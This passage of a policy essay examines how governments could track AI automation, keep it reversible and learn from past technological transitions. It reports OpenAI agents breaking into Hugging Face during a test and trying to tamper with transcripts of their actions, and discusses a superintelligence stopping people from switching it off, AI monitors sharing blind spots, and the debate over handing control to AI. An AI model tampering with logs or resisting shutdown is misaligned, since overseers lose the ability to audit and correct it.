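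Anthropic also distinguishes conversations in which a person works with Claude from those in which the person hands the task over. In January 2026 it classed 52% of conversations on its consumer service as collaboration and 45% as automation. Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software mostly automate, and a few months earlier Anthropic had put the automated share of their use at 77%. A government that saw only the consumer figures would underestimate how much work firms were handing over.

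The index covers only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic decides what to publish and when. A conversation about contract law may also come from a student rather than a lawyer. The objection about general-purpose models was that one model can enter many sectors at once, but the index shows that the company running the model can also track its use across many sectors, faster than any statistics office. Companies can't do this for models that people download and run on their own machines.

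### A gap among young workers

Young people looking for their first jobs may be the first affected by automation, since a firm can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tested this with monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The study grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared workers of different ages within the same firms. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to the less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such decline.

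In their August 2026 update, the researchers put the gap at 19% but still report no widespread displacement. The gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs have disappeared. If employment fell by 9% in exposed occupations and grew by 12% elsewhere, the gap would be 1 − 0.91/1.12, or about 19%.

Critics point out that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, young people were already likely to struggle to find office work for other reasons. American interest rates had risen steeply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. In 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations across the whole workforce was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that some of the shift began before ChatGPT. In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a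 survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1%.

The Stanford team can answer part of this. Comparing workers within the same firm removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm, such as higher borrowing costs, and the gap remained when they left out technology companies. But the comparison can't remove the effect of changes to the same kinds of job everywhere, such as firms moving junior office work abroad. The Danish result contradicts the Stanford finding less than it seems to, because it averages over people who already had jobs, while the Stanford gap mostly reflects people who weren't hired. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

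Thompson and the two essayists agree that the broader economy looks normal, with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable. This is little reassurance, because Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly differ before 2027. Payroll records of young workers are more useful than the unemployment rate, mainly because they may show sooner whether the change is modest or extreme.

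### More code, slightly more software

Software development is further along, so it gives a better idea of what the indicators would look like elsewhere. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes how Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured the whole process from writing code to people using the software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. An official's estimate of AI's effect would therefore depend on the stage they tracked, ranging from very large for code to possibly none for downloads.

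Narayanan has a simple explanation. Developers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then test, deliver and maintain it. He thinks the writing and debugging was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI makes that third 2.8 times as fast, which is one way to read a rise of 180%, the time needed for a release falls from 1 to

2/3 + (1/3)/2.8 ≈ 0.79,

and the number of releases rises by about 27%. That is very close to the 30% in the study. The match may be partly luck, since a third is a rough guess and 180% is the top of a range. But the calculation also gives a useful warning sign. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by no more than 50%, so a much larger increase would suggest that AI had begun to take over the deciding and delivering too.

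People's own estimates of their productivity are a poor substitute for such data. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

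Company announcements about layoffs are also poor evidence of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at firms that had blamed AI for cutting software jobs and found that all of them were under financial pressure. Such firms have a reason to cite AI, because investing in it sounds better to shareholders than having hired too many people.

### The laboratories' own figures

Almost all the figures on the automation of AI research come from the companies doing that research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Anthropic also has a research automation index, which estimates the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The index rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

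The code figure can be high even if AI has replaced no human work. If people at the company wrote 100 lines a day both before and after adopting AI, and AI added 400 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share would be 80%. The research index comes closer to what a government needs to know, but it depends on judgements about which work counts and how much supervision is "high-level". Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it has conflicting incentives, since investors like a high number but regulators might object to one.

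Other companies' disclosures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI reports that its staff use AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports that its staff use it for almost all work involving code, to varying degrees. A regulator could not determine from either statement whether automation had doubled since the spring. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

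Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI's role in AI development would grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrived. The index has risen without a visible jump, but it has risen quickly, by 25 points in five months. If it kept rising at that rate, it would pass 50% around January 2027. A government that reviewed AI research every March would have found 1% in 2026 and might find more than 50% in 2027. Sarma and colleagues also suggested 50% as a trigger, though for AI research as a whole and not for one company.

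Sarma and colleagues think AI laboratories can track automated research far better than outsiders who try to infer it from indirect signs. They suggest combining several imperfect measures, including the length of task an AI can finish alone and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

Besides research spending, the compulsory reports that Chan and colleagues propose could show independent auditors how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how a company decides to use an internal system more widely, who oversees that system, and what has gone wrong. The records would need protection from editing by the AI, because auditors might otherwise learn nothing from them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

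### Driverless cars and software compared

In California, a company that wants to run driverless taxis needs one permit to test cars with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the cars to the public. A separate agency has to approve paid rides. So before the first passenger gets in, officials know who will operate the cars and where. The fleet also grows slowly, because someone has to build, insure and park each additional taxi.

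Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, the national road safety agency, whether or not anyone was to blame. Under rules NHTSA introduced in June 2025, they have five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone or sends them to hospital. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. Surprisingly, the companies don't have to say how many miles their cars have driven, so NHTSA can't tell from the crash reports alone whether 20 crashes happened over one million miles or ten million.

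The system also depends on companies telling the whole truth. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise met officials the next day but, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, showed them only the part of the video before the dragging. The department heard about the rest from another agency and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Officials took 22 days to respond, even though the cars needed permits, companies had to report crashes, and this crash happened on a public street. But they did learn what had happened and had the power to stop the cars, and NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports.

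Suppose that in January a large software company lets AI agents take over most of its programming. It needs no permit and files no report. The Census Bureau learns nothing new, because the company has for years answered yes when asked whether it uses AI. Customers receive the next version of the product with no label showing whether people or AI wrote it. If the company then hires fewer graduates in the summer, payroll data may show a dip by the autumn, but they won't separate the effect of AI from other reasons for hiring less. Detailed official figures on programmers follow a year or more later, and they don't give the cause either.

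Officials would probably hear of a serious flaw sooner. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. But makers don't have to say whether AI wrote the faulty code, so regulators couldn't tell from the reports alone whether automation was making software more dangerous.

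Without disclosure rules, the public depends on what companies choose to announce. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the agents' logs. Nobody outside the company could check how much people had helped, or whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems available online. The claim may well be true, but a regulator could not have relied on it, and no rule entitled anyone to see the evidence.

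Copying the vehicle rules would be a mistake, because requiring a permit for every AI-written program would create too much paperwork for small firms, and most programs can't physically injure anyone. It would be less burdensome to ask the few companies that sell the most capable models for regular figures on how customers in each sector use them. Anthropic already produces something similar voluntarily. The same companies could also report on their own research, where a delay would matter most.

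Driverless cars may also become harder to track. Millions of privately owned cars already have the cameras and computers for some automated driving. If a software update could make them fully driverless, the number of driverless cars on the road would no longer depend on how fast companies could build taxis, and permit rules would be the main barrier to a sudden increase.

### Indicators and their delays

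| Indicator | What it measures | Delay | Who controls the data | Would it reveal a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle permits | Who may operate, and where | None, since approval comes first | State regulators | Yes, unless a software update changes cars already on the road |
| Serious crash reports | Safety failures | Five days | Companies, which report to NHTSA | Yes for safety, but not for jobs |
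| Census survey of firms | Share of firms using AI at all | Weeks | Census Bureau | Poorly, because deeper use doesn't change the answer |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Tasks people give to Claude | Months | Anthropic | Perhaps, for one company's customers |
| Payroll records | Employment by age and occupation | Weeks inside the payroll company, months for a published study | Private payroll companies | It would show a hiring collapse, but not the cause |
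| Detailed official job figures | Employment and pay by occupation | A year or more | Bureau of Labor Statistics | No |
| Code activity and releases | Programming output and finished products | Days for public projects, months for a study | Software platforms and researchers | Yes in public projects, but not inside companies |
| Share of AI research automated | How far AI does the work of AI researchers | About a month in 2026, with no deadline | AI companies | Yes, if the company reports often and honestly |
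| Division of research spending | Whether automated research could speed itself up | Not yet required | AI companies | It could give warning beforehand |

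## Whether gradual change would stay under human control

Better figures on automation would help a government see a change coming, but the government might still be unable to control it. A health ministry could know exactly how many diagnoses AI makes each month but be unable to return the work to doctors, because the medical schools closed years ago. Control requires both legal authority and people who can do the work without AI.

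Paul Christiano says that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect a rapid intelligence explosion going wrong, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. A slower transition would ease that problem, but people could still lose their influence in full view, as AI replaced them in many small steps that each seemed sensible. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

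### Institutions that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems also can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

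Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI did most of the work, a smaller share of income would reach ordinary people, and firms would have less reason to make what those people need.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could supply the revenue and force that states now get from people.

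The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that wrote, recommended and passed on ideas would weaken this limit. Kulveit and colleagues' main example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations with it spread online and entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting, though the harm so far has been small.

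Humans could gradually lose control without anyone planning it. A firm that has people check every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI. Governments save money by replacing officials with AI systems, which also don't take bribes.

The best real-world evidence comes from states that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can ignore them more easily. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a state becomes somewhat less dependent on its citizens. Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed them.

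People's leverage may not decline steadily. While some essential tasks still need people, the workers who do them can shut down the economy by going on strike. But a small group with that power, such as electricians, won't necessarily use it for everyone else. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. A government that used wages as its warning sign would see little trouble until quite late.

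### How the losses add up

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to protect people from a bad economy, or votes to protect them from a bad state, can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and voters demand a tax on AI companies to pay for something like *AI 2040*'s citizens' dividend. Nobody goes hungry, but the government now gets its money from a few companies, and citizens get theirs from the government. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep the arrangement they prefer.

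Gradual change could lead to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people are rich, crime is low and public services work well, but people no longer have much say in where society is going. Ordinary statistics on growth and crime would not reveal this loss of influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

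*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and lost trust in institutions, weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing about existential risk from AI instead concerns a decisive event, such as a superintelligence seizing power.

Harms that a country could survive one at a time might add up. Suppose repairing a hospital system after a major cyberattack takes three months. If attacks come every six months, the hospitals recover fully each time, but if they come every two months, a year of attacks creates 18 months of repair work and the hospitals end the year six months behind. A flood they could once have handled might then overwhelm them. An agency that assessed each attack separately might see nothing alarming, because no attack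 was worse than the one before.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a scenario of gradual disempowerment into a flowchart, in which more capable AI leads to wider use, which pushes people out of viable jobs until they can't afford to live. The paper concludes that much of the risk management would have to come late in this chain, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. These measures would help against poverty, but people whose needs are met could still lose their influence.

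### A public that fights back

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the accounts of gradual change by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh leave the social mechanisms underspecified. In both accounts, feedback loops only make things worse, the public mostly watches, and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere.

Jedlička lists several mechanisms that could redirect events. People's beliefs about AI can affect what happens, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Those who lose work or status may organise, as American screenwriters did in 2023 when they went on strike partly over AI, and people whose income depends on AI may organise against them. Early technical and legal choices can be hard to undo. Because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions, each may end up with a different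 relationship to AI.

He calls one possible result a "social singularity", in which the reaction to expected superintelligence is strong enough to change how AI develops, perhaps before any superintelligence exists. If enough people believe superintelligence is coming, their reaction could prevent it.

Jedlička's critique makes a smooth slide into disempowerment seem less likely, but the danger remains. Public resistance works best while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Jedlička acknowledges that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. Lock-in also supports Kulveit and colleagues' case, since it makes early replacements harder to reverse. Jedlička shows that more than one outcome is possible, but he doesn't offer a way to predict which mechanism would prevail,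 so his paper is less useful for estimating the odds.

### Votes, taxes and oversight by AI

The most obvious reply to the disempowerment argument is that voters and courts would keep their formal powers, and this is a strong reply as long as people can carry out their decisions. AI systems can't vote, and a parliament could ban them from any public office tomorrow. But if those systems had been doing the work of thousands of experienced officials, the parliament couldn't replace them overnight.

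Governments can also tax the owners of AI and share the money. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that they would. He argues that economic elites have accepted public schools and welfare partly because they needed healthy, educated workers, and would have no reason to support a basic income once machines replaced those workers. But voters don't need the elites' support if the taxes already exist and the state can still collect them, so the better conclusion is that governments should set up the taxes early. Carvalho presents his scenario as an unlikely extreme. He recommends changes to political institutions, and competition policy to prevent a few AI companies from gaining control of the whole economy.

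The most hopeful reply is that AI could improve oversight. An audit office that now checks one government contract in a hundred could use AI to check them all. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for humans to follow.

How well this works depends on whether the checkers make different mistakes. If one AI checker misses 10% of errors and a second, independent checker also misses 10%, together they miss only 1%. If both use the same model and have the same blind spots, they still miss about 10%. People could catch some of the remaining errors by reading the reasoning that models write out. But OpenAI's Greg Brockman expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

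### A tax authority in four stages

An imaginary tax authority has 6,000 people who can assess a complicated tax return, and it automates in four stages. Each experienced assessor can train two newcomers at a time, and training takes three years, so the workforce can at most triple every three years. The last column shows how long it would take to get back to 6,000 assessors if nobody left.

| Stage | What the software does | Experienced assessors left | Time to go back |
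|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts returns and drafts letters, while people make every decision | 6,000 | Days |
| 2 | Assesses simple returns | 4,000 | Up to three years, or months if former staff come back |
| 3 | Assesses nearly all returns, while people check a sample and hear appeals | 1,000 | About six years |
| 4 | Also decides appeals and adjusts the detailed rules every week | 100 | About 12 years, if it is still possible |

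Every step toward full automation is easy to defend. If people make mistakes on 3% of tax returns and the software on 1%, automating all ten million returns a year prevents 200,000 wrong tax bills. Refunds arrive sooner, and the tax authority costs less to run. A minister who refused to automate would have to explain why taxpayers should put up with the extra mistakes.

At stage 2, changing course is still fairly easy. Many former assessors live nearby and remember the job, and the files contain reasons that a person can read. The last good chance to turn back comes before stage 3, when the authority closes its training school. Nothing goes wrong that year, because the remaining staff are the most experienced.

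By stage 4 the authority has few staff left, and they have checked the software's work for years but have rarely assessed a return from scratch. The files hold scores instead of written reasons. Large companies use AI to prepare their returns too, and some of these returns are now far too long for a person to read. Even 6,000 well-trained assessors couldn't do the old job any more, so the government would have to simplify the tax code before it could switch the software off.

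Suppose a newspaper then shows that the software treats one region unfairly. The change was not secret, because the authority has published yearly figures on automated decisions, and Parliament has the legal right to stop it. But the government can't go without taxes for 12 years, so it asks the supplier to correct the software and relies on another AI system to confirm that the correction worked.

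Automation has also removed a safeguard that was never written into law, the need for many officials to cooperate. A government that wanted to harass its opponents with audits once needed hundreds of officials, and some would have refused or told a journalist. At stage 4 it may need only a few people with access to the automated system's settings.

### The dispute over handing control to AI

In late 2026, people began arguing about whether AI companies planned to hand over control to AI. Critics use "handoverism" for the view that people should let a trustworthy superintelligence direct humanity's future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) found the view common in San Francisco. A man building AI at one of the large companies told her that a handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

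Teslo objects that most of humanity has not consented to handing control to an AI, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. She considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of such a handover, though Plan A leaves ordinary policy to people. Scott Alexander seems to go further in a recent essay. As she reads him, he would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

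The companies say they oppose giving up human control. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported on 4 November that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress. In a podcast interview covered by TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Altman warned that people might give up control, deliberately or by accident, and be unable to regain it.

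On 25 November the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei thought people would and should safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic disputed this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. In a reply reproduced in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called government by AI "a terrible idea" and said that the case against autocracy applies to it word for word.

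Amodei thinks automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, will save many lives, but that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses to give workers time to adapt. He says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. He accuses some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

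Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has also rejected a handover of society to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the idea a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, though he says not everyone who holds the view thinks a handover would be good.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that Amodei's reply matches his earlier public statements, but objects that the companies have no workable alternative. He thinks the only approach that might do better is not building superintelligence, because the others he has seen either involve something worse or would soon break down. His example is Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, who wants trusted AI systems to monitor the others and keep any misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. The plan needs a limit on the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce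 one.

Mowshowitz doesn't know of a good alternative, but he hasn't shown that none exists. Still, the companies' statements don't answer his argument. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that developers shouldn't train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control. That is a sensible test for one system, but people could lose control of an economy even if every AI system in it followed its instructions. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks has a similar weakness. The imaginary tax authority automated one task at a time, and nobody ever decided to let AI govern. But Amodei does name some kinds of automation he would limit.

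### What keeps a stage reversible

A stage is reversible if people could return to the previous one on terms they would accept. For important services, this means that some people have to keep doing the work. If the tax authority had kept 2,000 assessors and given them a random third of the returns, it could have rebuilt its full workforce in three years. It could also have compared their results with the software's and perhaps found the unfair treatment much earlier. This would have cost about a third of the old wage bill each year. That expense seems reasonable for courts, tax collection and power grids, but not for minor services such as sorting photographs.

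If serious faults usually take two years to appear, an authority shouldn't dismiss its staff or close its training school after one successful year. It should also keep records that people can read, and require the same of companies that file returns with it.

The people who can order a reversal must also be willing to order one. A minister whose budget depends on one AI company, and who gets advice about that company from its own model, would find it hard to switch the company's systems off. Using several suppliers and having a broad tax base would reduce this dependence. Keeping human police and soldiers matters even more, because they can refuse orders to ignore a court ruling or an election result.

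Competition between countries makes all of this harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them, because a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. An agreement that limits only AI capability wouldn't solve this. Under Plan A's capability cap, for example, firms and governments could keep handing more work to AI systems. To keep that handover reversible, the agreement would also have to limit how far members automate their most important institutions.

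These measures all assume that people can still switch off the AI systems. A superintelligence with the goal of staying in charge could probably stop people from switching it off, even in a country that had kept many human tax assessors. Governments should therefore treat the step to superintelligence as irreversible and demand evidence of its safety first.

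## What earlier technological changes suggest about speed and adaptation

People on all sides of the debate about AI's pace cite history. Those who expect AI to spread slowly often compare it to electricity, which took about forty years to transform American factories. OpenAI compares the coming change to the industrialisation that led to the New Deal, and supporters of an international agreement look to nuclear treaties. Some of these comparisons are about how long a technology took to change the economy. The ones more relevant to a managed transition are about how long governments took to make rules that worked.

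### Slow growth and slower wages

British growth was very slow in the early Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) reports that output per worker grew by 0.26% a year between 1760 and 1800. At that rate, it would take more than 250 years to double. Growth reached 0.63% a year between 1800 and 1830, as the famous inventions came into use, and passed 1% only after 1830.

In Britain's Industrial Revolution, wages at first rose much more slowly than output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The economic historian Robert Allen calls the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Allen argues that new technology raised the demand for capital, which increased profits, and that owners invested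 part of those profits in more machines. In his account, wages began to keep pace with output once the stock of capital had caught up with the technology.

The economists Carl Frey, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have cited this episode as a warning about AI. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the warning relies on outdated figures. Newer estimates put the rise in output per worker at 38%, and Allen's own price index implies wages rose by 18%. Labour's share of national income didn't fall in the first half of the nineteenth century. Crafts puts it at about 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860.

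Wages could lag without labour's share falling because workers didn't buy the same mix of things that Britain produced. Cotton cloth became much cheaper, but Britain exported a lot of it, and workers spent most of their money on food and rent. Something similar could happen if AI made software and legal advice nearly free but left housing as expensive as before. Capital's share of income, which Dynan and colleagues suggest as a trigger for new policies, might hardly move while workers fell behind.

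Population growth also complicates the comparison. Britain's population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770, and Crafts calculates that this would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier times. Two other recent studies find that wages rose by 35% and 47% between 1780 and 1840, though he sees no good reason to prefer their data. The long wage lag is therefore a weak precedent for AI, while the slow early growth is a stronger one because Allen and Crafts agree about it.

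### Why factories took forty years to gain from electricity

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1899, the economic historian Paul David reports, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. David (1990) estimates that electricity took roughly two more decades to reach half of homes and supply half of factory power.

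Productivity gains took longer. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, find that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by over 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity mostly because of their buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. Many owners first added electric motors that each turned the shaft for a group of machines, which saved little. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then build on a single storey, place machines in the order of the work, and stop one section without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and it made no financial sense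 to demolish an old one that still worked.

If factories last forty years and owners switch to electric motors only when they replace a worn-out factory, 2.5% of factories convert each year and half have converted after twenty years, however good the motors are. Cheap power and easy credit can speed this up, and America had both by the 1920s.

David and Wright also give much of the credit to politics and the labour market. Electricity companies largely escaped regulation by town governments, which helped them raise money and build regional networks. The end of mass immigration from Europe raised industrial wages to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier, and gave employers a reason to keep experienced workers and use them well. The delay might have been quite different with other immigration laws or without the First World War, so nobody should assume the same forty years for AI.

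David's account has become a standard argument for patience about AI. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, applies it to chatbots. The account also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that large economic effects will take decades. David himself was writing about computers. Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, about two decades after the first personal computers, but it slowed again about ten years later. The computer therefore also fits the pattern of a long delay, though the delay was roughly half as long as the dynamo's.

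### How fast technologies cross borders

Economists have also measured how long inventions take to reach other countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer ones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. They infer each country's adoption lag from the shape of its usage curve.

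| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The lags have clearly shrunk, but the table probably overstates the decline. The data for 4G end in 2023, so no country could have shown a lag of more than 14 years. The 4G figures also count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Fink and colleagues discarded 43% of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. Their summary gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, yet the only two such technologies in their results have lags of 7 and 2 years.

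Generative AI was faster still. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the UN agency for patents and copyright, notes that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. But this measure counts a country as soon as a few people there use the website. Wide use takes longer, and by mid-2026 only about a fifth of American firms reported using AI.

Heavy use of a technology has long lagged behind its arrival. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that over two centuries poorer countries narrowed the delay before a technology arrived but fell further behind in how much they used it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use personal computers about half as intensively as rich ones, and cars about a quarter as intensively. Within a given technology, developing countries do catch up. *Five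 Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) puts the average rate of convergence at 4% a year, which closes half of a gap in about 17 years.

Shorter adoption lags make governing harder in one respect, because governments have less time to learn from other countries. Rich countries used to adopt a technology 20 to 80 years before the global average, so most governments could see what went wrong elsewhere and copy the rules that worked. Kenya's government, for example, had decades to learn from American and European road laws. But a new AI model may reach every country in the same week.

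Some technologies still spread slowly, mainly because of law or physical equipment. WIPO reports that a genetically modified crop takes 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval. Nuclear power took twenty years to reach 1% of the market in France, even though the country embraced it. Governments can also change the speed. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of American cotton land but only five in South Africa, partly because approval there was simpler. If governments can speed up adoption by simplifying approval, they can presumably also slow it down, so they may be able to manage the pace of AI in regulated sectors.

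### From recognised harm to a working rule

The table below shows how long governments took to respond to a harm, measured from an early, prominent warning to the first enforceable rule that covered most of the problem.

| Harm | Early warning | First attempt | Working rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in British mills | Doctors' report, 1784 | Act of 1802 | Factory Act, 1833 | 49 |
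| Child labour in the United States | National campaign, 1904 | Federal law of 1916 | Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938 | 34 |
| Unemployment and poverty in old age, United States | Crash of 1929 | State laws | Social Security Act, 1935 | 6 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, 1945 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, 1970 | 25 |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Scientific paper, 1974 | National bans on some aerosols, from 1978 | Montreal Protocol in force, 1989 | 15 |

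The dates involve some judgement. For instance, poverty in old age was a familiar problem long before 1929, and Germany introduced public pensions in 1889. The cases are also famous partly because they eventually produced a rule, so they leave out harms that governments never dealt with. Five cases are far too few to show whether governments are getting faster.

In 1784, doctors in Manchester investigated an outbreak of fever at a cotton mill and objected to the long hours children worked there. Parliament limited apprentices to 12 hours a day in 1802 but left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, and mill owners mostly ignored the law. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under 9, limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week, and created a paid inspectorate.

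Four inspectors had to cover about 3,000 mills. An inspector working alone and visiting one mill every working day would have needed two and a half years to see his share. Britain also had no civil registration of births until 1837, so surgeons had to judge from a child's appearance whether the child was old enough to work. An AI authority without a reliable register of chips would face a similar problem, because it could not establish the facts it needed to apply even a clear law.

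OpenAI cites the Progressive Era and the New Deal to argue that governments need a new social contract for AI. Its paper, as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, says earlier transitions created prosperity but "required proactive political choices" to spread it. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI considers speed the main difference this time. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) warns that incremental policy changes won't be enough.

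The history supports OpenAI's claim that the gains didn't spread by themselves, but reform took discouragingly long. Congress restricted child labour in 1916, and the Supreme Court overturned the law two years later. The Court overturned a second law in 1922, and a lasting national law came only in 1938, more than half a century after the first electric power stations opened.

Social Security took much less time because of the Depression, which put about a quarter of American workers out of a job by 1933. Even so, the government didn't pay the first monthly pensions until 1940, and the original law left out farm workers and domestic servants. A government that waited for a comparable crisis before acting on AI might pass a law quickly, but millions of people would already have lost their incomes.

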